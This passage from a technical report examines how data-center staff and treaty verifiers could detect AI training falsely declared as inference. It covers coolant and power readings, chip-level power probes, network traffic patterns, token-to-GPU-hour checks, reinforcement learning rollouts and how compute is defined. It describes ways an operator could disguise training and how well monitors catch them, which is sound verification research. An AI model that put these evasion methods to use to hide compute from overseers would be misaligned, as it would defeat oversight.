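Water has a specific heat of about 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree Celsius, and the additives in many coolants lower it slightly. If 2.9 kilograms of water pass through a rack each second and come out 10°C warmer, the water is carrying away about 120 kilowatts of heat, roughly the full load of a rack with 72 Blackwell chips. Those readings would contradict a declaration that the rack was idle.

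Supply and return temperatures are standard readings, according to *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026). The technician also needs the flow rate, because many cooling systems change the pump speed to hold the temperature steady. A busy rack and an idle one may then return water at the same temperature, but the busy one needs much more of it. In an air-cooled server, faster fans are similar but rougher evidence of a heavy load.

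The electricity used for cooling is a poorer guide because it depends on the weather. At Meta's site, the power for chillers, pumps and fans rose in summer and sometimes exceeded the planned amount. Cooling power can also rise and fall daily, since afternoons are warmer than nights. An engineer who looked only at the building's total power might mistake this for daily changes in user demand. Meta plans for cooling and other mechanical systems to take about a tenth of each main switchboard's power, so the weather could explain a daily change of a few percent in the total, but not a fall by half.

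Cooling data can't show the timing of the power swings in a training run, because coolant and metal take much longer than a second to warm up and cool down, so their temperatures average out the swings as a slow power meter does. Engineers can use cooling data to confirm that the chips are working and roughly how hard, but batch inference at the same power would produce the same temperatures.

### Probes on individual chips

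A probe attached to a single chip's power cable can show far more than a facility meter, but no data center uses one in normal operation. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the cable of one H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen.

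The main sign used to identify training was the brief dip in power during the optimizer update, which happens even on a single chip. The probe measures only rapid changes in current, so it can't replace an ordinary meter for total load.

Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded training disguised in four ways. They tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It detected at least 99% of recordings for three of the disguises and 48–88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that checked for the optimizer update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

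The 97% doesn't necessarily carry over to other recordings, even with the same kind of chip and probe. Kimpson later tried two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's software on new recordings made at a lower sampling rate. One version classified all of the prompt processing as training. The other did so only 2.4% of the time, but it never detected one form of hidden training.

Kimpson's own method needs no examples of training. It learns only what the declared work looks like, in this case a chip generating tokens, processing prompts or sitting idle, and flags anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, disguised or not. In a longer test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, typically after three seconds.

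An alarm from this method indicates undeclared work, which isn't necessarily training. The alarm was on almost constantly while the chip ran non-AI work, and the method flagged all prompt processing when Kimpson left that out of the recordings it learned from. When it learned from only a single day's recordings, it flagged an average of 29% of ordinary token generation on other days.

More seriously, the method can fail without any sign. If the recordings of declared work include some training, the monitor may treat later training as normal and raise no alert. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings and then test the monitor with work known to be training. Cluster-operations staff could help by checking the scheduler and servers to confirm what was running at the time.

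Each study used a single chip, and Kimpson's used a model with only 168 million weights. The H200 tested was a card with its own power cable. Chips in large training clusters usually sit on shared boards without individual power cables, so a verifier might need a different sensor. Someone would also have to install the probes, protect them from tampering and maintain them. A run at the 10^24 cap would use 1,000 H100s, and neither study tested whether one probe could monitor several chips at once.

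## Reading network layout and traffic

Power readings can show that two racks are busy at the same time, but not that they are working on the same job. Network readings are better evidence of a shared job, because chips that train one model together have to exchange data at every step. Serving a model to users once needed so little internal traffic that engineers could distinguish it from training by volume alone. Operators now serve large models in ways that use more internal traffic, so volume is a less reliable test, and engineers also have to look at where the data goes and when.

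### The networks in a cluster

*SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster that the authors' employer, SAKURA internet, built and runs. The cluster has 100 servers with eight H100s each, and each server has four kinds of connection.

| Network | What it connects | Capacity in each server | Main traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | The eight chips in one server | Hundreds of gigabytes a second per chip | Parts of the same calculation |
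| Back-end network | Chips in different servers | Eight ports of 400 gigabits a second, one per chip | Gradients and intermediate results |
| Storage network | Servers and shared storage | Two ports of 400 gigabits a second | Training data and checkpoints |
| Management network | Servers and administrators | One port of 1 gigabit a second | Logins and monitoring |

In Nvidia's GB200 racks, NVLink connects all 72 chips instead of eight. At a site that serves a chatbot, a front-end network carries users' requests and the model's answers. At many sites, it also carries storage traffic.

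The back-end network has layers of switches. On the SAKURA cluster, 16 leaf switches connect to the servers, and eight spine switches connect the leaf switches to each other. Larger sites add more layers. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta network with switches for each rack, each zone and each building, and cables that join neighboring buildings. More than 100,000 chips can work on one job over this network, although a message between buildings takes about 30 times as long as one within a rack.

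### What network engineers configure and see

Network engineers maintain the cables and switches, and they order and monitor the links to other sites. On a shared cluster, they also divide the servers into partitions so that one customer's machines can't reach another's. A partition limits the size of an ordinary training run, because chips that can't reach each other can't average their gradients. A run inside a partition of 128 H100s would take about seven and a half months to reach the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP.

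Konishi and colleagues read their port counters about once a minute, which they warn smooths out the short bursts within a training step. A switch's counters also combine the traffic of every job using the switch. While Konishi and colleagues were measuring a job on 32 servers, another job on six servers inflated the switch readings. To measure one job, an engineer needs the counters on the servers' own network cards and the scheduler's list of which servers the job holds.

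Congestion counters show when too many chips are sending data at once. As a switch's queue fills, the switch marks packets so that the senders slow down, and if the queue keeps growing, it sends its neighbors a pause signal. Marks and pauses that appear on many switches at the same moment suggest that the chips are working in sync. But Konishi and colleagues didn't collect these counters during their study, so an inspector can't assume that a site has a history of them.

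### How much data a gradient exchange moves

On a large cluster, many copies of the model average their gradients after each training step, often by a method called a ring all-reduce:

1. The copies form a ring, and each divides its gradients into as many pieces as there are copies.
2. Each copy sends one piece to the next copy, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After one trip around the ring, every copy holds the finished total for one piece.
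3. The finished pieces travel around the ring again, until every copy has all of them.

Each trip moves nearly the full set of gradients out of every copy. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, give the total as

data sent by each copy = N × bytes per gradient × 2(d − 1) ÷ d

where N is the number of weights and d is the number of copies. With 70 billion weights and two bytes for each gradient, the gradients take up 140 gigabytes. When there are many copies, each one sends about 280 gigabytes per step. If a copy spans 64 chips, each chip sends about 4.4 gigabytes.

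On 1,024 H100s at 40% utilization, a step with 4 million tokens takes about four seconds, so each chip sends roughly 1 gigabyte a second on average. Scher and Thiergart (2024) reach almost the same figure for a larger model in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They calculate that a group of 128 chips training Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, would have to send and receive 131 gigabytes of gradients a second, or about 1 gigabyte per chip.

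A serving chip sends far less data to users as text than the gradient traffic described above. Scher and Thiergart use a figure of 1,000 generated tokens a second on 16 chips, or about 63 per chip. Chatbots usually send each token separately, and Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that formatting adds about 200 bytes to each one. That comes to about 13 kilobytes a second per chip, roughly 80,000 times less than the gradient traffic.

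Even so, gradient exchange doesn't use the cables' full capacity all the time. A 400-gigabit-per-second port can send 4.4 gigabytes in about a tenth of a second, and may then send little until the next step. In the two large jobs that Konishi and colleagues measured, the busiest ports averaged 19% and 23% of their capacity over a minute.

The night-shift engineer's observation that the cables between the 3,000 chips were nearly full is therefore harder to interpret. If those chips were training the 70-billion-weight model as just described, gradient exchange would use only about 6% of the cables' capacity. Some training programs move much more data because they also split the weights across many chips and gather them again at every step. The engineer should also check whether the dashboard was showing averages or brief peaks.

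Engineers can't identify training from a fixed share of traffic on the back-end network, because the share depends on how the software divides the model. Li and colleagues found that splitting individual layers across chips produced more than 99% of the traffic in the dense models they measured. Software usually keeps this traffic inside a server. In a 2,048-chip run reported in *NIXT* (2026), about 70% of the bytes crossed the network cards and 30% stayed on NVLink. Most of the traffic that leaves the server is gradient exchange. *MonkeyTree* (2026) reports that gradient exchange was 7.5 times as large as the traffic between successive groups of layers for one model and 29 times as large for another.

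### Serving that fills the back-end network

The comparison with 13 kilobytes a second works only if traffic within a copy of the model stays inside one server. For many of the largest models, it no longer does.

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain dozens or hundreds of small networks called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. The experts are spread over many chips, so each of these layers needs two exchanges, one to send the tokens to their experts and one to bring the results back. Si and colleagues put each exchange at a few megabytes when a model is serving users. Suppose a model has 60 such layers, each exchange moves 3 megabytes per chip, and the chips generate 20 tokens a second for each user. Each chip would then send about 7 gigabytes a second, some of it over NVLink.

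The other reason is that operators often process prompts on one group of chips and generate answers on another, because the two phases have different hardware needs. The first group produces a large set of intermediate results for each prompt, called the KV cache, and must send it to the second. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) calls this split the standard approach for large-scale serving. In its measurements, a server with eight H200 chips processing 32,000-token prompts produced cache data at about 60 gigabits a second, or 0.9 gigabytes a second per chip.

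| Traffic | Average per chip |
|---|---|
| Gradient exchange, 70 billion weights on 1,024 H100s | 1 GB/s |
| Gradient exchange, Llama 3.1 (Scher and Thiergart) | 1 GB/s |
| Cache transfer (*Prefill-as-a-Service*) | 0.9 GB/s |
| Expert exchange while serving, invented example | Up to 7 GB/s |
| Text sent to users | 13 KB/s |

Cache transfers can keep the network busy for as long as processing the prompt keeps the chips busy. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) analyzed a week of records from one application at the Chinese company Alibaba and found that moving the cache typically took 1.1 times as long as processing the prompt. *ARK* (2026) lists the Kimi chatbot and a published setup that serves DeepSeek-V3 on 96 H100s among the services that split the work this way.

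An engineer's report that the back-end network is busy therefore doesn't by itself distinguish training from serving, since heavy traffic is now normal for both. The network's configuration can help explain the traffic. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a system that sends cache transfers over a different network from the expert exchanges, so that neither delays the other. *ExpertPlex* (2026), a research system, gives prompt processing a lower priority than generation when they share a link. If an operator says heavy traffic comes from this kind of serving, an inspector can ask the network engineers whether they have set up anything similar. The absence of such a setup wouldn't prove the operator wrong, since many serving systems work without one.

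### What still separates the two

Traffic inside a server is a poor indicator of training. Scher and Thiergart, in a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, judge that it "may not be a useful differentiator", because training and inference both benefit from splitting a model across neighboring chips. Rahman and Tajdari, however, report that their classifier learned to recognize the exchanges of one common training method, and that this helped it detect disguised runs. A person reading NVLink totals would have much less information than the classifier did.

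Three features of the wider network are more useful.

**Synchronized bursts across the whole cluster.** Li and colleagues recorded one chip's traffic during training and found regular bursts and pauses of predictable length. In an ordinary training run, thousands of chips follow the same pattern together. When a model is serving users, expert exchanges are also synchronized, but only among the chips that hold one copy of the model, perhaps 96 of them. Cache transfers start whenever a prompt is finished, so their timing follows the arrival of requests. An engineer needs several readings a second to see the bursts directly. Ordinary counters are too slow for this, so the best substitute is to watch for a server failure, when the traffic of the whole job drops to almost nothing. Scher and Thiergart warn that an operator could probably disguise synchronized changes at little cost.

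During training, a ring all-reduce shares gradients between copies of the model, and every chip sends about as much as it receives. Copies that serve users have no gradients to share. Their cache transfers mostly go one way, so the ports on the prompt-processing servers send far more than they receive. Expert exchanges go both ways but normally stay within a copy. An engineer can check this with flow records, which list the machines that exchanged data and how much. Many separate groups of a hundred chips fit serving. Training is much more likely if the records show 3,000 chips in one connected group, with equal amounts moving in both directions between the same partners hour after hour. Some serving systems also connect the groups by letting copies reuse each other's caches, but the amounts and partners should then change with demand.

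The direction of traffic within a single copy of a model also helps distinguish training from inference. When a model's early layers are on one server and its later layers on another, inference sends large intermediate results forward and very little back. Training also sends gradients back through the same servers, in amounts similar to what went forward.

**Little outward traffic.** A training run needs almost no contact with users. But even a busy chatbot sends few bytes, so an engineer can easily misread this sign. At 13 kilobytes a second per chip, a service on 4,000 chips would send about 50 megabytes a second, less than half a percent of the capacity of one 100-gigabit-per-second link. On a graph scaled to that capacity, the service would look idle. Counting requests or open connections is more reliable than measuring bytes. Overnight document processing and inference for the company's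 own staff also produce little outward traffic, so this sign is the weakest of the three.

None of these papers reports a test of the three features together on a cluster with real users, so their combined error rate is unknown. The features are least reliable for reinforcement learning, because the chips that generate rollouts produce traffic like a serving cluster's.

Rollout chips need a new copy of the weights after every update or every few updates. *TensorHub* (2026) tested this with the training chips in one data center and the rollout chips in another. A training step took 68 seconds, and in the unoptimized version each rollout chip waited 7.8 seconds for new weights. An ordinary chatbot's servers load weights only when a copy starts or the company releases a new version. If a site declared for serving receives a file the size of the whole model every minute or two, day after day,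 its engineers have good reason to ask where the file comes from.

### Layout as evidence

A site's network layout shows what the site can do. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a large model could be served on about ten chips, and more efficiently on perhaps 128. An operator that planned only to serve such models could save money by using fast links within groups of that size and slower links between them. If a site is declared for serving but has one uniform fast network across thousands of chips, its operator has paid for network speed that serving doesn't obviously need.

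Engineers can measure oversubscription from the topology map by comparing a switch's capacity toward the servers with its capacity toward the rest of the network. On the SAKURA cluster the two are equal, so any half of the chips can exchange data with the other half at full speed. Meta's network for Llama 3 had one-seventh as much capacity between zones as within them. Meta raised that ratio from 1:7 to 1:2.8 for its larger training cluster.

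A serving hall may have a network suited to training for a common and innocent reason. Chips are expensive and demand changes, so an operator may build every hall to the same design and switch halls between training and serving as needed. Meta uses the same communication software for both. *Prefill-as-a-Service* says that conventional systems that process prompts and generate answers on separate machines also depend on a tightly connected network. Some operators, however, build for training and serving differently. The *TensorHub* test used one data center with chips optimized for training and another with chips optimized for inference.

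A network divided into partitions is fairly good evidence against a large conventional training run, while a uniform network is only weak evidence of a breach. Changes to the network are more informative than its original design. For example, a network engineer might receive a request to merge eight partitions into one, although the declared use of the hall hasn't changed, and two days later all the chips in the new partition might go to full power. The change request would give an inspector a date, a list of servers and the requester's name.

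### Training across several sites

An operator can also spread one run over several sites. Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues, some of them at Nvidia, say in *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (2026) that training on tens of thousands of chips now spans multiple data centers. Gradient exchanges arriving over long-distance links can collide with local traffic, and the switches then drop packets before the senders can slow down. In simulations, storing the overflow in extra buffers shortened training steps by up to 14%.

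Runs of this kind need very fast links, which network engineers at both ends have to order, test and repair. *GeoPipe* (2025), which tested training on 64 Huawei chips in three data centers, describes dedicated high-speed networks between sites as too expensive to be practical. An operator that had bought such links for a group of serving sites would therefore need to explain why.

Other methods need much less capacity, because each site trains separately for a while before the sites combine their results. So far they have worked mostly at a small scale. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) trained one small model on three supercomputers. When the sites exchanged results once every 1,000 steps, communication added just 6% to the time. But after 20,000 steps the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a model trained at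 a single site.

The most advanced example with published details comes from three US nuclear weapons laboratories. According to *From Pilots to Production* (2026), they first further trained Llama models with up to 70 billion weights on scientific papers divided among the three sites. They have since moved the system to larger classified machines, including El Capitan, and used it to train models on their own data. This was further training of existing models, so it doesn't show that anyone has trained a leading model from scratch this way.

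Infrequent exchanges are harder to notice, but they leave a pattern on the links between sites. If the 70-billion-weight model took four seconds per step and the sites exchanged results every 1,000 steps, each site would send and receive about 140 gigabytes roughly every 70 minutes. On a link of 100 gigabits a second, that takes about 11 seconds. A one-minute average would show a spike to about a fifth of the link's capacity, but an hourly average would show almost nothing. Backups and copies of finished models also cause spikes, but they mostly go in one direction. Spikes of the same size in both directions, at regular intervals for weeks, are hard to explain as anything but training.

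An operator might also divide a run that would fit in one building, to keep each site's share below a reporting threshold.

### Bandwidth limits and network taps

Scher and Thiergart propose a network that would permit inference but not training. It would connect chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and a limit of 1 megabit a second between groups. They chose the limit to let text through while making training about 100 times slower, even with methods that need 10,000 times less communication than usual. Loading Llama 3.1 at that speed would take 75 days, so the operator would be allowed to use the full speed at intervals, such as once every 48 hours.

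The limit may be too tight for a real chatbot. If every 16 chips generated 1,000 tokens a second, a group of 128 would generate 8,000. With 200 bytes of formatting around each token, the group would need to send about 13 megabits a second. The operator would have to send bare tokens out of the group and add the formatting elsewhere. It would also have to keep prompt processing and generation in the same group, because cache transfers from a single server would need 60,000 times the permitted speed.

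Network taps would record traffic without limiting its speed. Cankaya and colleagues propose placing them on every link between a data center and the outside world. The taps would give the verifier a fingerprint of the data, and the verifier could later ask the operator for the original data to check against it. This would make it harder to smuggle out the results of undeclared work, but wouldn't directly stop the work. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* explains that the back-end network is harder to tap because it carries far more data, any delay slows the chips, and the numbers that cross it mean little on their own.

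Both proposals fail if the operator has a cable that the verifier doesn't know about. The network engineers who maintain the cables are most likely to know of one.

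## Whether training labeled as inference would deceive the staff

An operator that wanted to mislead its staff about a training run would most likely call it inference. It might change only the label, or it might also alter the computation to look like inference. Some workloads combine training and inference, and people could honestly disagree about what to call them.

### A false label on an ordinary training run

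Suppose an operator declares that a cluster of 8,000 H200 chips is serving chatbot customers, but uses all of them to train one model. An H200 has the same peak rate as an H100 and more memory. At 40% utilization, the cluster would pass 10^22 FLOP in under an hour and the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP in less than four days.

The operator can easily change the job's name, the project code it is billed to and its description in the capacity plan. Some employees never see anything else about a job. But the training program still has to run in the same way on the same machines, so most other records stay the same.

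| Record | What real serving would produce | What this run produces | Who meets the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Steady arrivals, with response times and errors | Almost none | Site reliability engineers |
| Job shape | Hundreds of replicas that fail separately | One job that stops and restarts on all 1,000 servers | Cluster-operations staff |
| Storage | Reads of the weights when a replica starts | Large checkpoint writes every few hours | Cluster-operations staff |
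| Load at night | A fall, if most customers live nearby | About 5.6 megawatts from the chips, day and night | Facilities staff |
| Power cadence | Irregular changes | Swings of perhaps 1.7 megawatts about once a second | Facilities staff with a fast meter |
| Back-end traffic | Separate groups of perhaps a hundred chips | Regular exchanges that link all 8,000 | Network engineers |
| GPU utilization | Close to 100% when busy | Close to 100% | Nobody, because the readings match |

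Site reliability engineers would probably notice first. A chatbot on 8,000 chips needs software to spread requests among the replicas, and alerts that wake someone when answers slow down. A training run has no users, so those systems would be missing or unused. The job would also stop about every six hours if it had the same per-chip failure rate as Meta's Llama 3 run. Each stop would be a complete outage if the job were really serving a chatbot, but the engineers would see no customer complaints.

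Some of the mismatches, seen alone, have innocent explanations. The Chinese company DeepSeek moves servers from its chatbot to research and training at night, when fewer people use the chatbot, according to company figures reprinted in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. Facilities staff at such a site might see level power around the clock even though the cluster does serve customers during the day. The scheduler would show the switch each evening. Under a rule that requires operators to report training, a declaration of "customer serving" would still be incomplete, because it would leave out the training done at night.

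### Tokens served against GPU-hours used

The simplest way to check the label is to compare the tokens that customers sent and received with the GPU-hours that the cluster used:

GPU-hours explained = tokens served ÷ tokens per GPU-hour

SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports that one H200 running this large open model handles 982 tokens a second, counting both prompts and answers, when each user receives 50 tokens a second. That is about 3.5 million tokens per GPU-hour. The 8,000 chips use 192,000 GPU-hours a day, so at that rate they should handle about 680 billion tokens a day.

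If the request logs showed only 40 billion tokens, serving them would take about 11,300 GPU-hours, or 470 chips running all day. The operator would have to explain what the other 7,500 chips were doing.

The answer depends heavily on the chip and on how quickly the operator wants each user to get a response. The H100 figures in this table come from SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*.

| Chip and setting | Tokens a second per chip | Chips needed for 40 billion tokens a day |
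|---|---|---|
| H200, highest throughput measured | 2,965 | 160 |
| H200, 30 tokens a second for each user | 1,388 | 330 |
| H200, 50 tokens a second for each user | 982 | 470 |
| H200, 100 tokens a second for each user | 249 | 1,900 |
| H100, highest throughput measured | 1,376 | 340 |
| H100, 50 tokens a second for each user | 74 | 6,200 |

On H200s, even the slowest of these settings leaves about three-quarters of the cluster unexplained. But if the chips were H100s, 40 billion tokens could account for 6,200 of them. Memory is a likely reason for the difference, because the model's weights take up about 671 gigabytes in an 8-bit format and a server with eight H100s has only 640.

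Real services can also process many more tokens per chip than a benchmark suggests. In one day in February 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot and programming interface handled 776 billion tokens on an average of about 1,800 H800s, a version of the H100 made for China, or nearly 5,000 tokens a second per chip. For more than half of the prompt tokens, the service reused stored results from earlier requests, which took little new computation. Excluding those tokens, the rate was about 2,800 a second per chip.

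An inspector should therefore measure throughput at the site itself. Engineers can pick a few replicas that they know are serving customers, divide their tokens by their GPU-hours, and apply that rate to the whole cluster. The operator's software writes the request logs, so someone should also compare the token count with customers' bills.

Even then, the check finds only large gaps. A run at the 10^24 cap needs 1,000 H200s, one-eighth of this cluster, for 29 days. The operator could account for those chips just by claiming that its replicas were 12% less efficient than the ones the inspector measured. Scheduler records would be better for finding a run of that size, because they would show one job holding 125 servers for a month.

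### When the operator disguises the computation

Altering the computation makes training harder to detect with Rahman and Tajdari's classifier or Kimpson and colleagues' power-monitoring method, but it slows training or reduces how much the model learns. Both studies tested software that reads instruments, not engineers who also handle requests and repairs. Changing a chip's power use doesn't add customer traffic, so staff can still compare the tokens served with the GPU-hours used. The extra GPU-hours needed for the disguise would widen the gap between the two.

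### Reinforcement learning is mostly inference

In reinforcement learning, an operator could truthfully call most of the work inference. The model being trained writes a batch of answers, called rollouts, and the software then scores them and updates the weights. A batch typically contains about 8,000 answers for a model with 32 billion weights, according to *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025), and scoring them takes very little time.

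Generating the rollouts usually takes up most of the time in a reinforcement learning run. *History Rhymes* (2025) measured its share of the time in training runs for a math model and a code model. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour and Assuncao, 2026) collected earlier measurements. *SortedRL* (2026) gives a figure for long answers, and *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) tested a small model on four chips.

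| Source | What it covers | Share taken by rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| *History Rhymes* | Math model, answers of up to 16,000 tokens | 91% of time |
| *History Rhymes* | Code model, answers of up to 16,000 tokens | 84% of time |
| *History Rhymes* | Answers of up to 32,000 tokens or more | Over 95% of time |
| Gholipour and Assuncao | Three sets of earlier measurements | About 70%, 85% and over 90% of time |
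| *SortedRL* | Answers of up to 16,000 tokens | Up to 70% of computing resources |
| *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* | Model with 1.5 billion weights | At least 50% of time |

The share depends mainly on how long the answers are. *SortedRL* predicts that it will grow as models learn longer tasks with many rounds of actions.

These figures measure time, whereas compute caps limit the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per weight, and training on it takes about 6. If the software trains once on every token it generates, generating rollouts accounts for 2 ÷ (2 + 6), or 25%, of the FLOP. Its share of the time is much larger because generation leaves the arithmetic units idle for much of the time.

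An engineer who uses the standard conversion from GPU-hours to FLOP would therefore overestimate the total. Suppose the same chips do both rollouts and updates, rollouts take 85% of the time, and the updates run at 40% utilization. Averaged over the whole run, the updates then use 15% × 40%, or 6%, of the chips' peak rate. Since the updates account for three-quarters of the arithmetic, average utilization for the whole run is 8%. Assuming 40% instead would overestimate the run's FLOP by a factor of five.

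Low utilization also makes reinforcement learning easier to notice, because a run needs more GPUs to finish in the same time. A run at the draft treaty's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP needs 100 H100s for 29 days at 40% utilization, but about 500 for the same 29 days at 8%. The calculation leaves out scoring and some extra arithmetic for long texts, and the result would change if the software trained on each answer more than once.

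### What separates rollouts from serving

A chip generating rollouts is doing inference by any physical test. According to *SortedRL*, memory speed limits its output just as it does when the chip serves customers. Applied Compute, a company that trains models with reinforcement learning, says its rollouts come from a high-performance inference engine, the kind of software that also runs chatbots. A verifier's power monitor would be correct if it classified these chips as doing inference.

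To tell reinforcement learning from customer serving, engineers have to look at where the outputs go. In customer serving, prompts arrive from outside the data center and the answers are sent back out. In reinforcement learning, the prompts come from a stored collection, and the answers go to scoring programs and then to the chips that update the weights. Checking tokens against GPU-hours works only if engineers count just the tokens that customers sent or received, because a count of all generated tokens would match the GPU-hours even during reinforcement learning.

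Outputs that stay inside the company aren't enough to show training, because its own staff and software agents also use its models. Repeated deliveries of new weights are much better evidence. *SortedRL* reports that one round of rollouts typically takes 15 to 20 minutes for a leading reasoning model with 32 billion weights. If the weights change after every round, each copy of the model receives a new 64-gigabyte file about two to four times an hour. Besides the network traffic, storage logs may list a long series of files of the same size.

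The timing of the work can also reveal training. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the update can't begin until the longest answer is finished, so chips that finish early wait. In one training step that *History Rhymes* examined, the first chip to finish sat idle for about 76% of the rollout phase, when the model generates its answers. In a phase of 15 to 20 minutes, that would be 11 to 15 minutes. Even a power meter that takes one reading a minute could show the chips going idle one after another and then all starting again together. A chatbot service would normally send new requests to the idle chips.

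Many newer systems don't have this pattern. In the setup Applied Compute describes, the chips generate rollouts continuously and put finished ones in a queue for the training software. An engineer who sees no pauses therefore can't rule out reinforcement learning.

The same chips or others must also run backward passes to update the weights. If this happens in the same building, staff can look for the ordinary signs of training while these passes run. But the TensorHub test showed that the updates can happen in a different data center. Engineers at the generating site would then see only inference and regular deliveries of weights.

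### Synthetic data, distillation and light fine-tuning

Three other kinds of work raise the same problem of what to count as training.

Developers often use one model to write text for training another. The first model's weights stay fixed while it generates this synthetic data, so no new weights are delivered, and engineers would see batch inference whose output goes to the company's own storage. To connect this inference to training, someone would have to find out which job later read the files.

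In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" model. The teacher does inference, while the smaller model goes through ordinary training. Suppose a teacher with 70 billion weights generates a trillion tokens to train an existing model with 8 billion weights. Generating the tokens takes 2 × 70 billion × 1 trillion, or 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Training on them takes 6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion, or 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The training alone is below the draft treaty's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP, but the two together are almost double it.

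Light fine-tuning is clearly training, but it may take very little compute. In the most common method, LoRA, the software freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. It still has to pass errors back through the frozen weights, but it doesn't need their gradients, so each token takes about 4 FLOP per weight instead of 6. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens would take about 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP, or two and a half hours on one server with eight H100s. That much compute is about 1/350 of the level at which the draft treaty starts requiring approval.

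A large fine-tuning job should still be visible. In the power model that Kimpson and colleagues adopted, fine-tuning has a slower cycle than other training, repeating every 1.4 to 3.3 seconds, and power falls by about 80% instead of 30%. A fine-tuning job on one server among a thousand would not noticeably change the facility's meter readings. Cluster-operations staff could find it in the job records, but they would have little reason to look. A false "inference" label on a job that small could easily last, but the operator would gain nothing from it under the draft treaty.

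### How the definition changes the answer

The draft treaty counts all reinforcement learning as training, but leaves open whether the FLOP spent on rollouts count toward its limits. Generating synthetic data fits its definition less clearly, because no parameters change during generation. A lawyer could argue that generation and the later training are one process. Scher and colleagues also include data generation in a separate definition of the methods used to create advanced models, so other parts of a treaty could cover it.

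The European Commission (2025) settled similar questions for the AI Act in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. To decide whether a model falls in the Act's strictest category, developers should generally count all the compute that contributed to its capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly available. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100.

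Dean and Larsen propose a different accounting from both the compute cap and the Commission's rule. They count any work that makes AI more capable as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. Their examples include data generation, data filtering and internal inference that supports training.

| Work | Draft treaty's training cap | European Commission | Dean and Larsen's capabilities research |
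|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates in reinforcement learning | Count | Count | Count |
| Rollouts | Part of a training run, but their FLOP may not count | Count, under the general rule | Count |
| Private synthetic data | Probably doesn't count by itself | Counts, including discarded samples | Counts |
| Training a teacher model | Counts as its own run | Doesn't count toward the smaller model | Counts |
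| Light fine-tuning | Counts, but needs no approval below 10^22 FLOP | Counts toward the model's total | Counts if it makes the model more capable |
| Testing a finished model | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Depends on the purpose |

If reinforcement learning software trains once on every answer, the dispute over rollouts affects only a quarter of the total compute. At the 8% utilization calculated above, a 29-day run on about 500 to 670 H100s would be over the 10^23 limit if rollouts counted and under it if they didn't. The 8,000-chip cluster would use more than ten times the limit either way.

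Whether generating samples counts as training matters much more when the developer discards most of them. In the Commission's example, generating 100 samples takes 200 units of arithmetic and training on 10 of them takes 60, so the total is more than four times the training alone. If the definition of training excludes generating synthetic data, an operator could use all 8,000 chips to generate training data for a month and truthfully tell a verifier that none of them had trained anything.

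Industry groups have argued for counting less training compute. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* says that developers shouldn't count versions of a model that they train and then discard, because the final model doesn't include information from them. But a developer that trains ten versions and keeps the best has used the other nine to find it. Infrastructure engineers would see ten jobs whose combined GPU-hours were far above the declared figure, even if the operator had followed the rule.

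Rules for fine-tuning also vary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties under the Commission's non-binding guidelines only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and a third of that is 13 times the draft treaty's limit on post-training. An engineer could therefore report a job that would seriously breach the treaty but create no new duties under the guidelines.

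Agreements will probably have to deal with inference more directly. Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 that agreements might need to focus on inference or post-training instead of pretraining. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that the effects on governance depend on whether developers use the extra inference to serve outside users or in training inside the lab. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* calls current compute measures an increasingly unreliable guide to capability, but doesn't conclude that governments should drop them.

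Under a training cap, an operator gains by labeling training as inference. That wouldn't help under Dean and Larsen's system, which also counts inference that supports training as capabilities research. The operator would have to claim that the work served customers. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's computing to 20% after the company agrees to slow down, while customer serving rises to 51%. Site reliability engineers are well placed to check such a claim because they can see whether customers are sending requests.

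Engineers would have more trouble identifying real customer conversations that the company later trains on, because nothing on the serving machines distinguishes them from other conversations. Dean and Larsen count these as capabilities research and put them at 2% of computing in their example. Engineers also can't tell from the machines whether an internal experiment is meant to make a model safer or more capable. Dean and Larsen admit that the line is hard to draw and that companies could misclassify work without meaning to deceive anyone. They suggest publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company has classed as something other than capabilities research.

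### How long each label would hold

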